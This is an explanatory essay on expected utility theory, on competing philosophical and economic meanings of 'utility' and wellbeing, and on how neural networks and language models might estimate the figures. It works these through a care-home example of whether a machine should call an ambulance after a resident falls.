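# Defining Utility for Machine Decisions and Estimating It with Learned Systems

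## How does expected utility turn beliefs and values into a choice?

Expected utility is a score for acts whose results are uncertain. To calculate it, a decision-maker lists the possible results of an act, gives each one a number for how good it is and another for how likely it is, and averages the first numbers using the second as weights. Expected utility theory holds that the best act is the one with the highest score. The theory's modern form goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and it remains the orthodox theory of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes how people should choose and often fails to predict how they do choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* acknowledges.

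A machine can follow the expected utility rule as well as a person can. The arithmetic is rarely the obstacle. It is harder to get the numbers, because a person or program has to supply a figure for how good each outcome is and a probability for each outcome of each act. Neural networks now output both kinds of figures. Whether those figures are really utilities and probabilities depends on how we define the terms, so it helps to start with a case small enough to do by hand.

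### A resident on the floor

A machine in a care home detects that a resident has fallen. It has two possible acts: call an ambulance, or wait and have the night staff watch her. Its observations don't establish whether she has a fracture, but they put the probability at 0.2. Whether she has one is the state, decision theorists' term for a fact that affects the result but is outside the decision-maker's control. An outcome is everything that matters about how things turn out, and two acts and two states give four outcomes. Each cell of the table gives the utility of one outcome.

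| | Fracture (chance 0.2) | No fracture (chance 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 1 |

The scale runs from 0 for death at home to 1 for no fracture and a quiet night. Death at home has no cell of its own and only sets the bottom of the scale.

The figures are invented, but a needless ambulance scores less than 1 because the trip is hard on the resident. An Australian study, *The rate, causes and predictors of ambulance call outs*, describes the transfer from an aged-care home to an emergency department as uncomfortable and disorientating, followed by long waits and a series of unfamiliar staff and tests. It also cites a review of such transfers in which the avoidable share ranged from 4 to 55 per cent.

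In symbols, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where U(o) is the utility of outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the decision-maker takes act A, and Σ means "add up over all the outcomes". For the resident:

- Call: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.88
- Wait: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84

So the machine should call, by a small margin. If the chance of a fracture is p, calling scores 0.9 − 0.1p and waiting scores 1 − 0.8p, so calling scores higher whenever p is above 1/7, or about 0.143.

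Medical decision theory uses the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic version by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. If B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not, treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and H is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the threshold is again 1/7.

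Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that utilities must not already include the probabilities. If a designer filling in such a table lowers the utility of "fracture, waited" because fractures are common in this home, the same risk is counted twice.

The 0.2 also deserves some suspicion. Only 1.8 per cent of falls in Australian aged-care homes cause a significant injury, according to *Factors Associated with Emergency Department Discharge After Falls in Residential Aged Care*. With 0.018 in the formula, waiting has an expected utility of about 0.99, against 0.90 for calling. A machine whose only information was that someone had fallen would therefore never call. To get to 0.2 it needs evidence about this resident, for instance that she cannot put weight on one leg. The same paper cites a Melbourne study of residents sent to hospital after a fall, in which 71 per cent of visits ended in discharge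 from the emergency department and 29 per cent did not. That makes 0.2 believable for a fall that worries the staff, although discharge is a rough stand-in for "no fracture".

Philosophers disagree about how to read the subscript A in P_A(o), the probability of outcome o if the decision-maker takes act A. Evidential decision theorists use ordinary conditional probability, which is the probability of the outcome given the news that the act occurs. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. The two readings lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing in it if she predicted that the player would take both.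 Taking only the closed box scores higher on the evidential reading, while taking both scores higher on the causal reading.

Calling an ambulance cannot break a hip, but records of past falls can still make the probability of a fracture differ between calling and waiting. Suppose that half of the residents for whom staff called an ambulance had fractures, compared with one in twenty of the rest. A machine that used those two frequencies as probabilities in the formula would score calling at 0.85 and waiting at 0.96. It would wait because fractures are more common in the records when staff called an ambulance.

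### Why a ranking is not enough

If the needless trip is worse than it first seemed, its utility might be 0.82 instead of the 0.9 in the table. A quiet night with no fracture still ranks first, followed by the needless trip, a fracture with an ambulance on its way, and a fracture left until morning. But the expected utility of calling is now 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.816, while that of waiting is still 0.84, so the machine waits.

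Utilities are called ordinal when only their order carries meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which talc is 1 and topaz is 8. Those numbers mean only that topaz scratches talc and talc does not scratch topaz. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well, so averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless. Squaring all four utilities in the original table, for example, preserves their ranking, but waiting now has a higher expected utility than calling, 0.808 to 0.776. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker who faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. Under one set of utilities, taking the umbrella comes out ahead by 5 to 4, but under another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order, leaving it at home comes out ahead by 4.4 to 4.

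The formula needs cardinal utility, meaning numbers whose differences can be compared but whose zero and unit can be chosen freely. The treatment threshold shows why, because it depends on the utilities only through B/H, a ratio of two differences. In the first table that ratio is 6. Replacing 0.9 with 0.82 lowers it to about 3.3, which raises the threshold from 1/7 to 3/13 (about 0.23), above the resident's probability of 0.2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and then adding a constant does not change the ratio, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two days warmed up more. For example, multiplying by 10 and subtracting 3 gives calling a score of 5.8 and waiting a score of 5.4, so calling still ranks higher.

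It is less obvious how to measure the differences in utility between outcomes. A person can say that one outcome is better than another, but will find it hard to say how much better without a scale. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed building the scale from choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she has no preference between the two. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. It is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. This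 method assumes that she values a lottery at its average utility, which is true of anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions set out by von Neumann and Morgenstern.

A utility of 0.9 for the needless ambulance trip makes it exactly as good as a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of the quiet night and a 10 per cent chance of death at home. At 0.82, the chance of death is 18 per cent. Few people would accept either risk to avoid some hours in a hospital corridor. These figures keep the arithmetic simple, but a real resident's utility for the trip might well be 0.99 or higher, and the machine should then call an ambulance on much weaker evidence.

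The zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary, so a loss of 0.1 for this resident can't be compared with a loss of 0.1 for the man in the next room from these numbers alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people can rank every holiday and every lottery in the same order even though one is thrilled by Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

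### Networks, losses and language models

Nobody can write out a table by hand for every fall in every home, but a learned system can estimate the numbers. A neural network is a program that turns a list of input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The inputs might be the resident's age, her pulse and how long she lay on the floor, and the output might be a number between 0 and 1, used as the chance of a fracture. No programmer writes the rule that links them. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the training procedure finds it by adjusting the weights when the network makes mistakes on examples.

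The training loss measures the network's mistakes by how badly its outputs fit the examples, so lower is better. For outputs that are probabilities, a common choice is surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. If the network gave a fracture a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 3.3 bits if the X-ray shows a fracture and about 0.15 bits if it doesn't. The training program calculates how a slight change to each weight would change the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples. Under suitable conditions, the outputs then settle near the averages in the data.

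Two errors can have the same loss but different effects on utility, so a loss is not a utility with the sign reversed. Suppose the network gives a fracture 0.9 and the X-ray is clear. The loss is 3.3 bits, the same as when it gave the fracture 0.1 and there was one. By the original table, the missed fracture lowers the resident's utility by 0.6, because the machine waits when it should have called, while the false alarm lowers it by 0.1.

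A language model is a neural network whose first training task is to predict text. Greene (2026) describes this training in *Compression and Intelligence*. The weights start at random. The network reads a sequence and, at each point, gives a probability to every symbol (usually a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The loss is the average surprisal of the symbols that did come next, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the true sequence more probable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that this one process produces. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, in a second stage, reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful and honest assistant, among other things.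 Reinforcement learning trains the model by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones.

The probabilities a language model directly produces are probabilities of words. If asked for the chance that the resident has a fracture, it may well write "20 per cent". That figure is different from the probability the model gave to the word "20", and neither is a utility.

### Four jobs that go by the name of estimating

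People who say a machine "estimates expected utility" may mean any of four jobs, which a worked example in the course notes *Making decisions* keeps separate. A company wants to show each user of its phone app one of three kinds of advertisement. The first earns $3 per minute from a user with an income above $50,000 and loses $1 on anyone else; the second earns $2 from everybody; the third earns $3 from lower-income users and loses $1 on the others. A trained program uses eight facts about a new user, such as education and occupation, to estimate an 83.3 per cent chance that her income is in the lower band. The expected revenues are −$0.33, $2.00 and $2.33, so the company shows her the third advertisement.

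Someone first decided what counts as good. Here that is the company's revenue, and the table leaves out what the user thinks of the advertisement. A separate study then measured the dollar values, the trained program made the predictions, and a single matrix multiplication computed the averages.

According to the notes, the program that predicts income never has to change when the utilities do. Leonard Savage built his 1954 theory of choice around the same separation, in which people have beliefs about states and preferences about outcomes. In the care home, one predictor can therefore serve residents with different preferences. A woman who dreads hospitals might give a needless trip a utility of 0.82, while her neighbour might give it 0.9. If each has a 0.2 chance of a fracture, the machine should wait in the woman's case and call in her neighbour's.

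The four jobs also go wrong in different ways. X-rays from enough falls will show whether the 0.2 is off, and further questions to the resident may show whether the 0.9 is off, provided she can answer them. No amount of data about falls will settle whether the outcome should include the ambulance crew's time and the other residents' sleep. Averaging is trivial with four cells but becomes a serious problem when there are too many outcomes to list. Engineers can also train a network to skip the table and output 0.88 for "call" directly. If the right figure was 0.816, the 0.88 doesn't show whether the network misestimated the chance of a broken hip or gave too little weight to the resident's fear of hospitals.

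## What have philosophers and economists meant by "utility"?

A needless ambulance trip has a utility of 0.82 for the woman who dreads hospitals. That number might measure how the trip would feel to her, how much worse it would make her life, or only how she would choose between the trip and various gambles. Philosophers and economists have used the word "utility" for all of these, and whether the machine calls an ambulance or waits can depend on which one its designer meant.

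### From usefulness to choice

In ordinary English, utility means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism in the late eighteenth century, narrowed it to usefulness for someone's good. He defined it as the property of an object "whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and he treated those five words as equivalent. In this sense, utility is a property of an ambulance, not of the resident whose happiness it produces. Bentham intended utility as a test for laws and actions.

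Economists took up utility to explain prices. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), W. S. Jevons quoted Bentham's definition and said it perfectly expressed what economists mean by the term. John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, credits Jevons as one of the first to distinguish clearly between total utility and marginal utility, which is the extra utility from one more unit of a good. Without that distinction, earlier utilitarians could make little use of utility in economics. After Jevons, as Broome (1999) explains in *‘Utility’*, economists came to use a person's utility to mean her own good, whereas Bentham had defined utility as a property of objects, so that a person's utility would be her usefulness in producing good.

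Jevons still thought of that good as a balance of pleasure over pain, which bothered his successors. Harsanyi gives two reasons: the hedonistic psychology behind it had become outdated, and people know their happiness only by introspection, whereas anyone can observe their choices. From Vilfredo Pareto onwards, economists increasingly explained behaviour by preferences and kept utility as a convenient way to represent them. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* cites a 1932 essay by Lionel Robbins for the claim that preferences are observable while pleasure and pain are not. Two years later, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of demand without using amounts of utility. They needed only the rate at which a shopper would swap one good for another, which is determined by how she ranks baskets of goods.

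But a ranking is still in the shopper's head. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting with her choices instead, an approach economists later named revealed preference. If she takes the tea when she could have had the coffee, she reveals that she prefers tea. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the idea an especially strict form in 2008. According to Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021), they hold that someone prefers x to y if and only if she would choose x over y given the opportunity.

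These changes made utility easier to observe but moved it far from what Bentham cared about. A resident with advanced dementia may make no choices from which anyone could infer a utility function, yet her nights can plainly go better or worse. The changes also left economists with only a ranking of options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries to make differences in utility measurable again, but economists soon disagreed about what those differences measure.

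### Do lottery choices measure wellbeing?

John Broome, a philosopher who has also worked as an economist, thinks the trouble comes from using "utility" with two meanings. When economists judge policies, they often add up people's utilities, meaning their wellbeing. When they describe behaviour, a person's utility is the value of a function that gives higher numbers to whatever she prefers. In this second sense, people maximise utility by definition, whether or not they pursue their own good. A father who goes hungry so that his children can eat may be maximising his utility while lowering his wellbeing. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome advises everyone to say "wellbeing" when that is what they mean.

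He thinks the ambiguity does most damage once lotteries come in. Many economists assume that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the kind built from choices between lotteries, measures wellbeing, or more exactly that

u = aw + b

where u is a person's utility, w is her wellbeing, and a and b are constants with a positive. Broome calls the assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have made it in 1738. It implies that risk to wellbeing is neutral, so that one unit of benefit for certain is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of two units or none. Suppose that what makes a day good for a philosopher is the number of hours she spends thinking about deep problems. On Bernoulli's Hypothesis, an hour for certain is no better for her than a coin toss for two hours or nothing. Broome finds it quite plausible that the certain hour is better.

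Expected utility theory allows for that. If her utility is the square root of her wellbeing, the certain hour has a utility of 1 and the coin toss has an expected utility of about 0.71, so she maximises expected utility by taking the certain hour. Bernoulli had already seen that $100 for certain may be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing. He applied this reasoning to risks to money but happened not to extend it to risks to wellbeing.

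This distinction can change the machine's choice. Suppose its designer asked how well each outcome would go for the woman who dreads hospitals, without mentioning lotteries. Suppose also that the answers were correct and matched the ambulance table, with 0.82 for the needless trip. Averaging these wellbeing values favours waiting, as before. But if risk to her wellbeing is bad for her in the way the square root describes, the machine should average the square roots. Calling then scores about 0.903 and waiting about 0.889, so it should call. If the 0.82 had instead come from her choices among lotteries, it would already reflect her attitude to risk, and the plain average would be correct.

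Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects their scale to wellbeing. Anyone could square all the utilities and describe the same person as maximising the expected value of the square root. In the original ambulance table, the needless trip would go from 0.9 to 0.81, and the machine, averaging square roots, would get the same scores as before and still call. Its choices therefore can't show whether the needless trip leaves the resident a tenth or nearly a fifth of the way down from the best outcome to the worst. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is convenient because it is the one on which a plain average works. But if a government used it to divide up income, Arrow objected, people's taste for gambling would determine their shares.

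Harsanyi disagreed, writing in 1975 that these utilities express the subjective importance people attach to their needs and interests, and so have a proper place in ethics. Broome thinks this reply rests on a mistake about what "utility" means, and he offers a better reply on Harsanyi's behalf.

It begins by asking what an amount of wellbeing could be, given that no instrument measures wellbeing. A plausible answer is that one benefit is larger than another if it counts for more when we weigh them against each other, as we do when we judge a lottery. Suppose that a needless trip for certain is better for a resident than an even chance of a quiet night or death at home. Compared with the trip, the gamble carries equal chances of an improvement, to the quiet night, and a drop, to death. Since the gamble is worse for her overall, the drop counts for more than the improvement, and it seems natural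 to conclude that the drop is larger. Enough comparisons of this kind produce a whole scale, the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.

On its own this argument is weak, because the gamble might be worse simply because risk to wellbeing is a bad thing. Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 strengthens it. In Broome's version the theorem has three premises:

- What is better for each person, among uncertain prospects, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
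- What is better overall satisfies them too.
- A prospect that is better for one person and at least as good for everybody else is better overall, and two prospects that are equally good for each person are equally good overall.

It follows that overall goodness is the sum of utilities that represent what is better for each person. So the same utilities determine how a resident's possible gains and losses weigh against each other in a gamble and how they weigh against other people's. If utilities determine both, it becomes much harder to say what an amount of wellbeing would be, other than utility.

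Prioritarians can still reject Bernoulli's Hypothesis. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but Broome argues that they must then provide another way to measure wellbeing. The economist Peter Diamond rejected the premise that overall betterness satisfies the axioms. Broome connects this dispute to fairness, which matters between people but not when weighing one person's risks. Bernoulli's Hypothesis therefore remains mainly a proposal about what to mean by an amount of wellbeing, and a designer who averages such amounts has knowingly or unknowingly adopted it.

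### What makes a life go well?

A designer who wants the machine to promote the resident's wellbeing also has to know what wellbeing is. The usual classification comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions before proposing a broader classification. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. On objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

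Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and its duration. Critics object that if amounts of pleasure simply add up, an oyster with some faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a human who lives eighty full years. Many people would refuse the oyster's life at any length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats a thought experiment by Robert Nozick as the weightier objection. He imagined a machine that could give you whatever experiences you value most, such as writing a great novel, without your ever knowing that you were on it. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, which suggests that more matters to us than how life feels from the inside. A similar case might be a care home nurse who tells a forgetful widow every evening that her husband will visit tomorrow, since a hedonist has to count the widow's comfort in full.

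Hedonists' best reply to the experience machine is that people get more pleasure when they don't aim at it. Someone absorbed in a game enjoys it more than someone checking whether she is enjoying it. So we benefit from believing that novels and friendships matter in themselves, even if only the pleasure matters. This explains why the machine would repel us even if hedonism were true, but it doesn't show that the repulsion is a mistake, and the encyclopedia treats the matter as unresolved. Harsanyi also objects that hedonists can't make sense of parents who sacrifice themselves for their children. His objection counts against the claim that people always act for their own pleasure, but a hedonist about wellbeing can accept that parents act for their children's sake.

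Preference theories avoid the experience machine objection, since a person who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. A preference is satisfied when what the person wants actually happens, whether or not she feels anything. Broome gives the example of wanting your children to prosper after your death. If they do, your preference is satisfied even though you feel nothing.

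People's actual preferences can rest on mistakes. Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than A. Harsanyi therefore uses informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He also excludes preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception. A terminally ill patient may still choose either to take strong painkillers or to refuse them. Freud refused them during his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not being able to think clearly, and on Harsanyi's view that considered judgment determines what was best for him.

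Even informed preferences face objections. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving each morning, which the addict can always satisfy at no cost. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, taking up the drug looks like a good idea. Preference theorists can reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some preference theorists accept that, if she is informed and has no neurosis, this is the best life for her. The encyclopedia raises a more general objection, which goes back to Aristotle. We want to write a great novel because we think it is worth doing, so wanting to write it can't be what makes it good.

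Informed preferences also have a practical drawback, because nobody can observe them directly. Harsanyi admits this and calls them theoretical constructs. Economists had turned to preferences largely because choices can be observed, and they lose much of that advantage once they correct the preferences enough to make them a believable account of wellbeing.

Objective-list theorists might include knowledge, friendship and health. Critics often call such lists élitist because they imply that things are good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. One reply is a hybrid theory on which friendship, say, benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it. Another is to put autonomy on the list, so that running one's own life is itself a good. A list theorist can also hold that the hospital would be good for the resident but that nobody may take her there against her will, since a theory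 of what is good for her doesn't by itself entitle anyone to impose it. Critics also object that the lists rest on intuition, but the arguments about oysters and grass rest on intuition too.

### What people choose and what they live through

Suppose that a designer accepts hedonism, at least for short unpleasant episodes like a trip to hospital. Economists used to say that people's choices are enough evidence of what gives them pleasure, because a rational person who wants pleasure will choose what gives her most of it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, argue that this inference often fails. They call the weight of an outcome in someone's decisions its decision utility, and its pleasantness or unpleasantness its experienced utility. A man with profound amnesia has two toasters, one of which shocks him when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten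 the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him despite their very different experienced utilities.

People with normal memories make related mistakes. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked patients at a Toronto hospital to report their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, then to rate the total amount of pain on a ten-point scale afterwards. The examinations varied widely in length, with a mean of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13. The correlation between length and the patients' overall rating was only 0.03, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and at the end had a correlation of 0.67 with the overall rating. For 53 other patients, an observer estimated the discomfort each minute, and the same average, calculated from those estimates, had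 a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' later ratings.

Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman had found much the same in an earlier experiment with films. Viewers moved a knob to show how they felt while watching sixteen clips, including one of a coral reef and one of an amputation. Each clip lasted about 45 or 120 seconds. The average of the peak and end feelings correlated with later ratings at 0.77 for the pleasant clips and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for that average, duration had almost no correlation with the ratings.

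If memory works like this, doctors should be able to improve a patient's memory of a procedure by adding some milder pain at the end. Suppose the discomfort peaks at 8 and is still 8 when the doctor stops, so the average of peak and end is 8. Another minute at 4 lowers that average to 6, although the patient has been through more discomfort in total. Redelmeier and Kahneman tested this in a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. These patients rated the procedure better overall, and the difference was highly significant, although significance doesn't measure the size of the difference. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the correlations, because patients with long and short examinations may differ in other ways.

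When people choose which of several experiences to repeat, they generally pick the one they remember as best or least bad. A machine that learned from their choices could therefore learn to prolong their pain, if they remembered the longer experience as less bad. Kahneman and his colleagues propose adding up the experience moment by moment and calling the sum total utility. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with two of the assumptions this requires. Time Neutrality requires that a moment count the same whenever it comes, and Separability requires, roughly, that the value of one stretch not depend on the others. Some philosophers think that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same total that gets worse, which is hard to reconcile with a plain sum. Adding up moments seems safer for twenty minutes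 of discomfort than for a decision about leaving home. Kahneman and his colleagues limit the method to cases where a separate value judgment has established that experience is what matters.

### The resident's numbers under each account

The woman who dreads hospitals can have several utilities for the same trip, depending on the definition. Suppose a hospital stay ended badly for her some years ago, and she believes any trip would mean weeks on a ward. Suppose also that a needless trip would actually cause her a few hours of moderate distress. Her belief is probably wrong, since most hospital visits in the Melbourne study ended in discharge from the emergency department.

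The other three outcomes keep their original utilities, and waiting scores 0.84 throughout. If t is the utility of the needless trip, calling scores 0.16 + 0.8t, so the machine should call when t is above 0.85. The values of t below are invented.

| What the number records | Needless trip (t) | Expected utility of calling | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual preferences among lotteries | 0.82 | 0.816 | Wait |
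| The preferences she would have if informed | 0.90 | 0.880 | Call |
| Her distress, added up over the trip | 0.87 | 0.856 | Call |
| Her distress as she would remember it | 0.80 | 0.800 | Wait |
| An objective list of health, safety and company | 0.95 | 0.920 | Call |
| The same list with autonomy added | 0.84 | 0.832 | Wait |

The informed figure is higher than the actual one because she would mind the trip less if she expected to be home the same day. Her remembered distress is worse than the sum because a bad hour near the end would make her remember the whole trip as worse. Adding autonomy to the list lowers the figure because she wants to stay where she is. These differences could be reversed for another resident.

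The last column also depends on whether the figures can be averaged. The two preference figures are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so the machine can average them as they stand. The other four are amounts of wellbeing, and averaging them assumes Bernoulli's Hypothesis. If risk to her wellbeing is bad for her in the way the square root describes, with death at home as the zero, the machine should call in all four of those cases. Better measurements would improve each number in the table, but the designer would still have to choose which row to use.

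### Real states or summaries of choice?

The machine also has a utility function, in the sense that a programmer wrote one for it or observers use one to describe its behaviour. Decision theorists disagree about what such a description means, even when it describes people.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism, the view that utilities, preferences and beliefs are real mental states. Behaviourists think these terms only redescribe what people do. Dietrich and List point out that physicists believe in electrons, which nobody sees directly, because their best theories couldn't be true without them. They argue that the best theories of economic choice likewise contain things that play the roles of preferences and beliefs, so economists who accept those theories should provisionally accept that these things exist. They count as mental states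 at least partly because of their roles, which are to motivate acts in the case of preferences and to represent the world in the case of beliefs.

Dietrich and List add a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes big apples takes the medium one when the bowl holds a large, a medium and a small apple. When the large one is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may have complicated preferences about apples in company, and we can't tell which from his choices alone. But he would give different reasons under each explanation, and might act differently elsewhere, so Dietrich and List conclude that one explanation can be right and another wrong.

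Moscati is unconvinced by the argument, which he thinks declares preferences real without showing that they are. He also points out that economists don't agree on a best theory. Some researchers explain choices by simple rules of thumb, with no preferences in the model. If theirs is the best theory, the same argument would lead us to conclude that people have rules of thumb in their minds rather than preferences.

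*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) defends the behavioural reading, even though Thoma accepts that people have desires and act on them. She argues that these desires are usually too general to serve as the preferences in decision theory. We explain why someone drinks coffee by saying that she likes coffee. A decision theorist needs a much more detailed preference, such as one for coffee on a morning when she isn't late and there is enough left for her flatmate, because her choices are consistent only at that level of detail. Most people never form an attitude to anything so specific. A woman who reaches for the coffee out of habit, but would stop herself before an important meeting, chooses consistently and for a reason without having formed such a detailed attitude.

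A mentalist can answer that the chooser weighs everything up unconsciously. Thoma replies that this weighing might as well produce the choice directly, since a mental state in between explains nothing more. On her reading, decision theory applies to any consistent chooser, including the rats and pigeons researchers have applied it to. Moscati agrees that leaving out the psychology has these benefits but objects that Thoma overlooks the drawbacks, which appear when people systematically violate the theory and someone has to find out why.

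Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is preferable for describing how agents behave, but that theorists need the behaviourist one to say how agents ought to choose. The second claim faces an objection in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez. If utility only measures what an agent chooses, decision theory can require her to be consistent, but it can't restrict what she chooses in a situation she has never met.

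When a designer has written a machine's utility function, part of the dispute is easy to settle. The program stores 0.82 as a utility, multiplies it by a probability and acts on the result, so a real state plays the role that Dietrich and List describe, and an engineer can read it. The number doesn't measure how well things go for the machine, and maximising it doesn't guarantee that things go well for the resident unless the designer chose an account of her good and measured it correctly.

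A behaviourist would look at what the machine does, which may not match the file. Suppose the stored table favours waiting, but another line of the program calls an ambulance whenever the night staff are busy. Mentalists can say that the machine has the utilities in the table and that a separate rule overrides them. For a behaviourist, the machine's utility function is whatever fits its choices, so it must depend on how busy the staff are. An engineer who wants to repair the machine needs to know about the extra line, while the resident's family will care more about when the ambulance comes.

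Many machines have no table of utilities to inspect, so observers can only attribute a utility function to them from their choices. They can infer very little from one choice. If the machine waits, it may assign the needless trip a utility of 0.82 and a fracture a probability of 0.2, or it may assign them 0.9 and 0.1. Observers who know the machine's probabilities can rule out one of these. A behaviourist accepts any function that fits all the machine's choices, but a mentalist treats the function as a hypothesis about what produces those choices, which could be false even if it fits them perfectly.

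It is not clear that a machine could make the mentalist's hypothesis true. Moscati reports that the philosopher Francesco Guala treats preferences as dispositions to choose. The mechanism behind these dispositions is mainly psychological in people but not in robots, so Guala would allow a mentalist reading only for people. Someone who thinks a mechanism only has to play the right role to count as psychological can disagree. Examining a machine's internals may not settle the question either. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute an influential argument that an interpreter who knew all the physical facts could work out what any agent believes and desires. If they are right, engineers who could read every weight in a network might still be unable to tell what the network desires.

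## When do preferences fix a utility scale?

A machine can average the utilities it gets from a resident's choices among lotteries only if those choices are consistent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the exact conditions. If and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms, some utility function has a higher expected value for whichever of two lotteries she prefers.

### The four axioms

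The notation A ≽ B means that someone likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means that she strictly prefers A, and A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries, and pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. She can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
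- **Continuity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Independence.** For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Adding the same chance of a third thing to both options doesn't change which she prefers.

Continuity implies that the resident would accept some chance of death, if it were small enough, to avoid a needless trip to hospital. Many people say that they would accept no chance of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Someone who really refused every such risk would need a lexicographic utility, a list of numbers that she compares one at a time, looking at the next number only to break a tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops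 a framework of this kind for machine decisions.

### From indifference chances to utilities

The proof builds the utility function the same way as the holiday scale, with the best outcome, the quiet night, at 1 and the worst, death at home, at 0. The resident chooses between the needless trip for certain and a lottery with chance p of the quiet night and chance 1 − p of death. She prefers the lottery at p = 1 and the trip at p = 0, so by continuity she is indifferent at some p in between. Independence ensures there is only one such p, because a bigger chance of the better outcome always makes the lottery better. If she is indifferent at p = 0.9, the trip's utility is 0.9. The same procedure gives 0.8 for a fracture with an ambulance on its way and 0.2 for a fracture left until morning.

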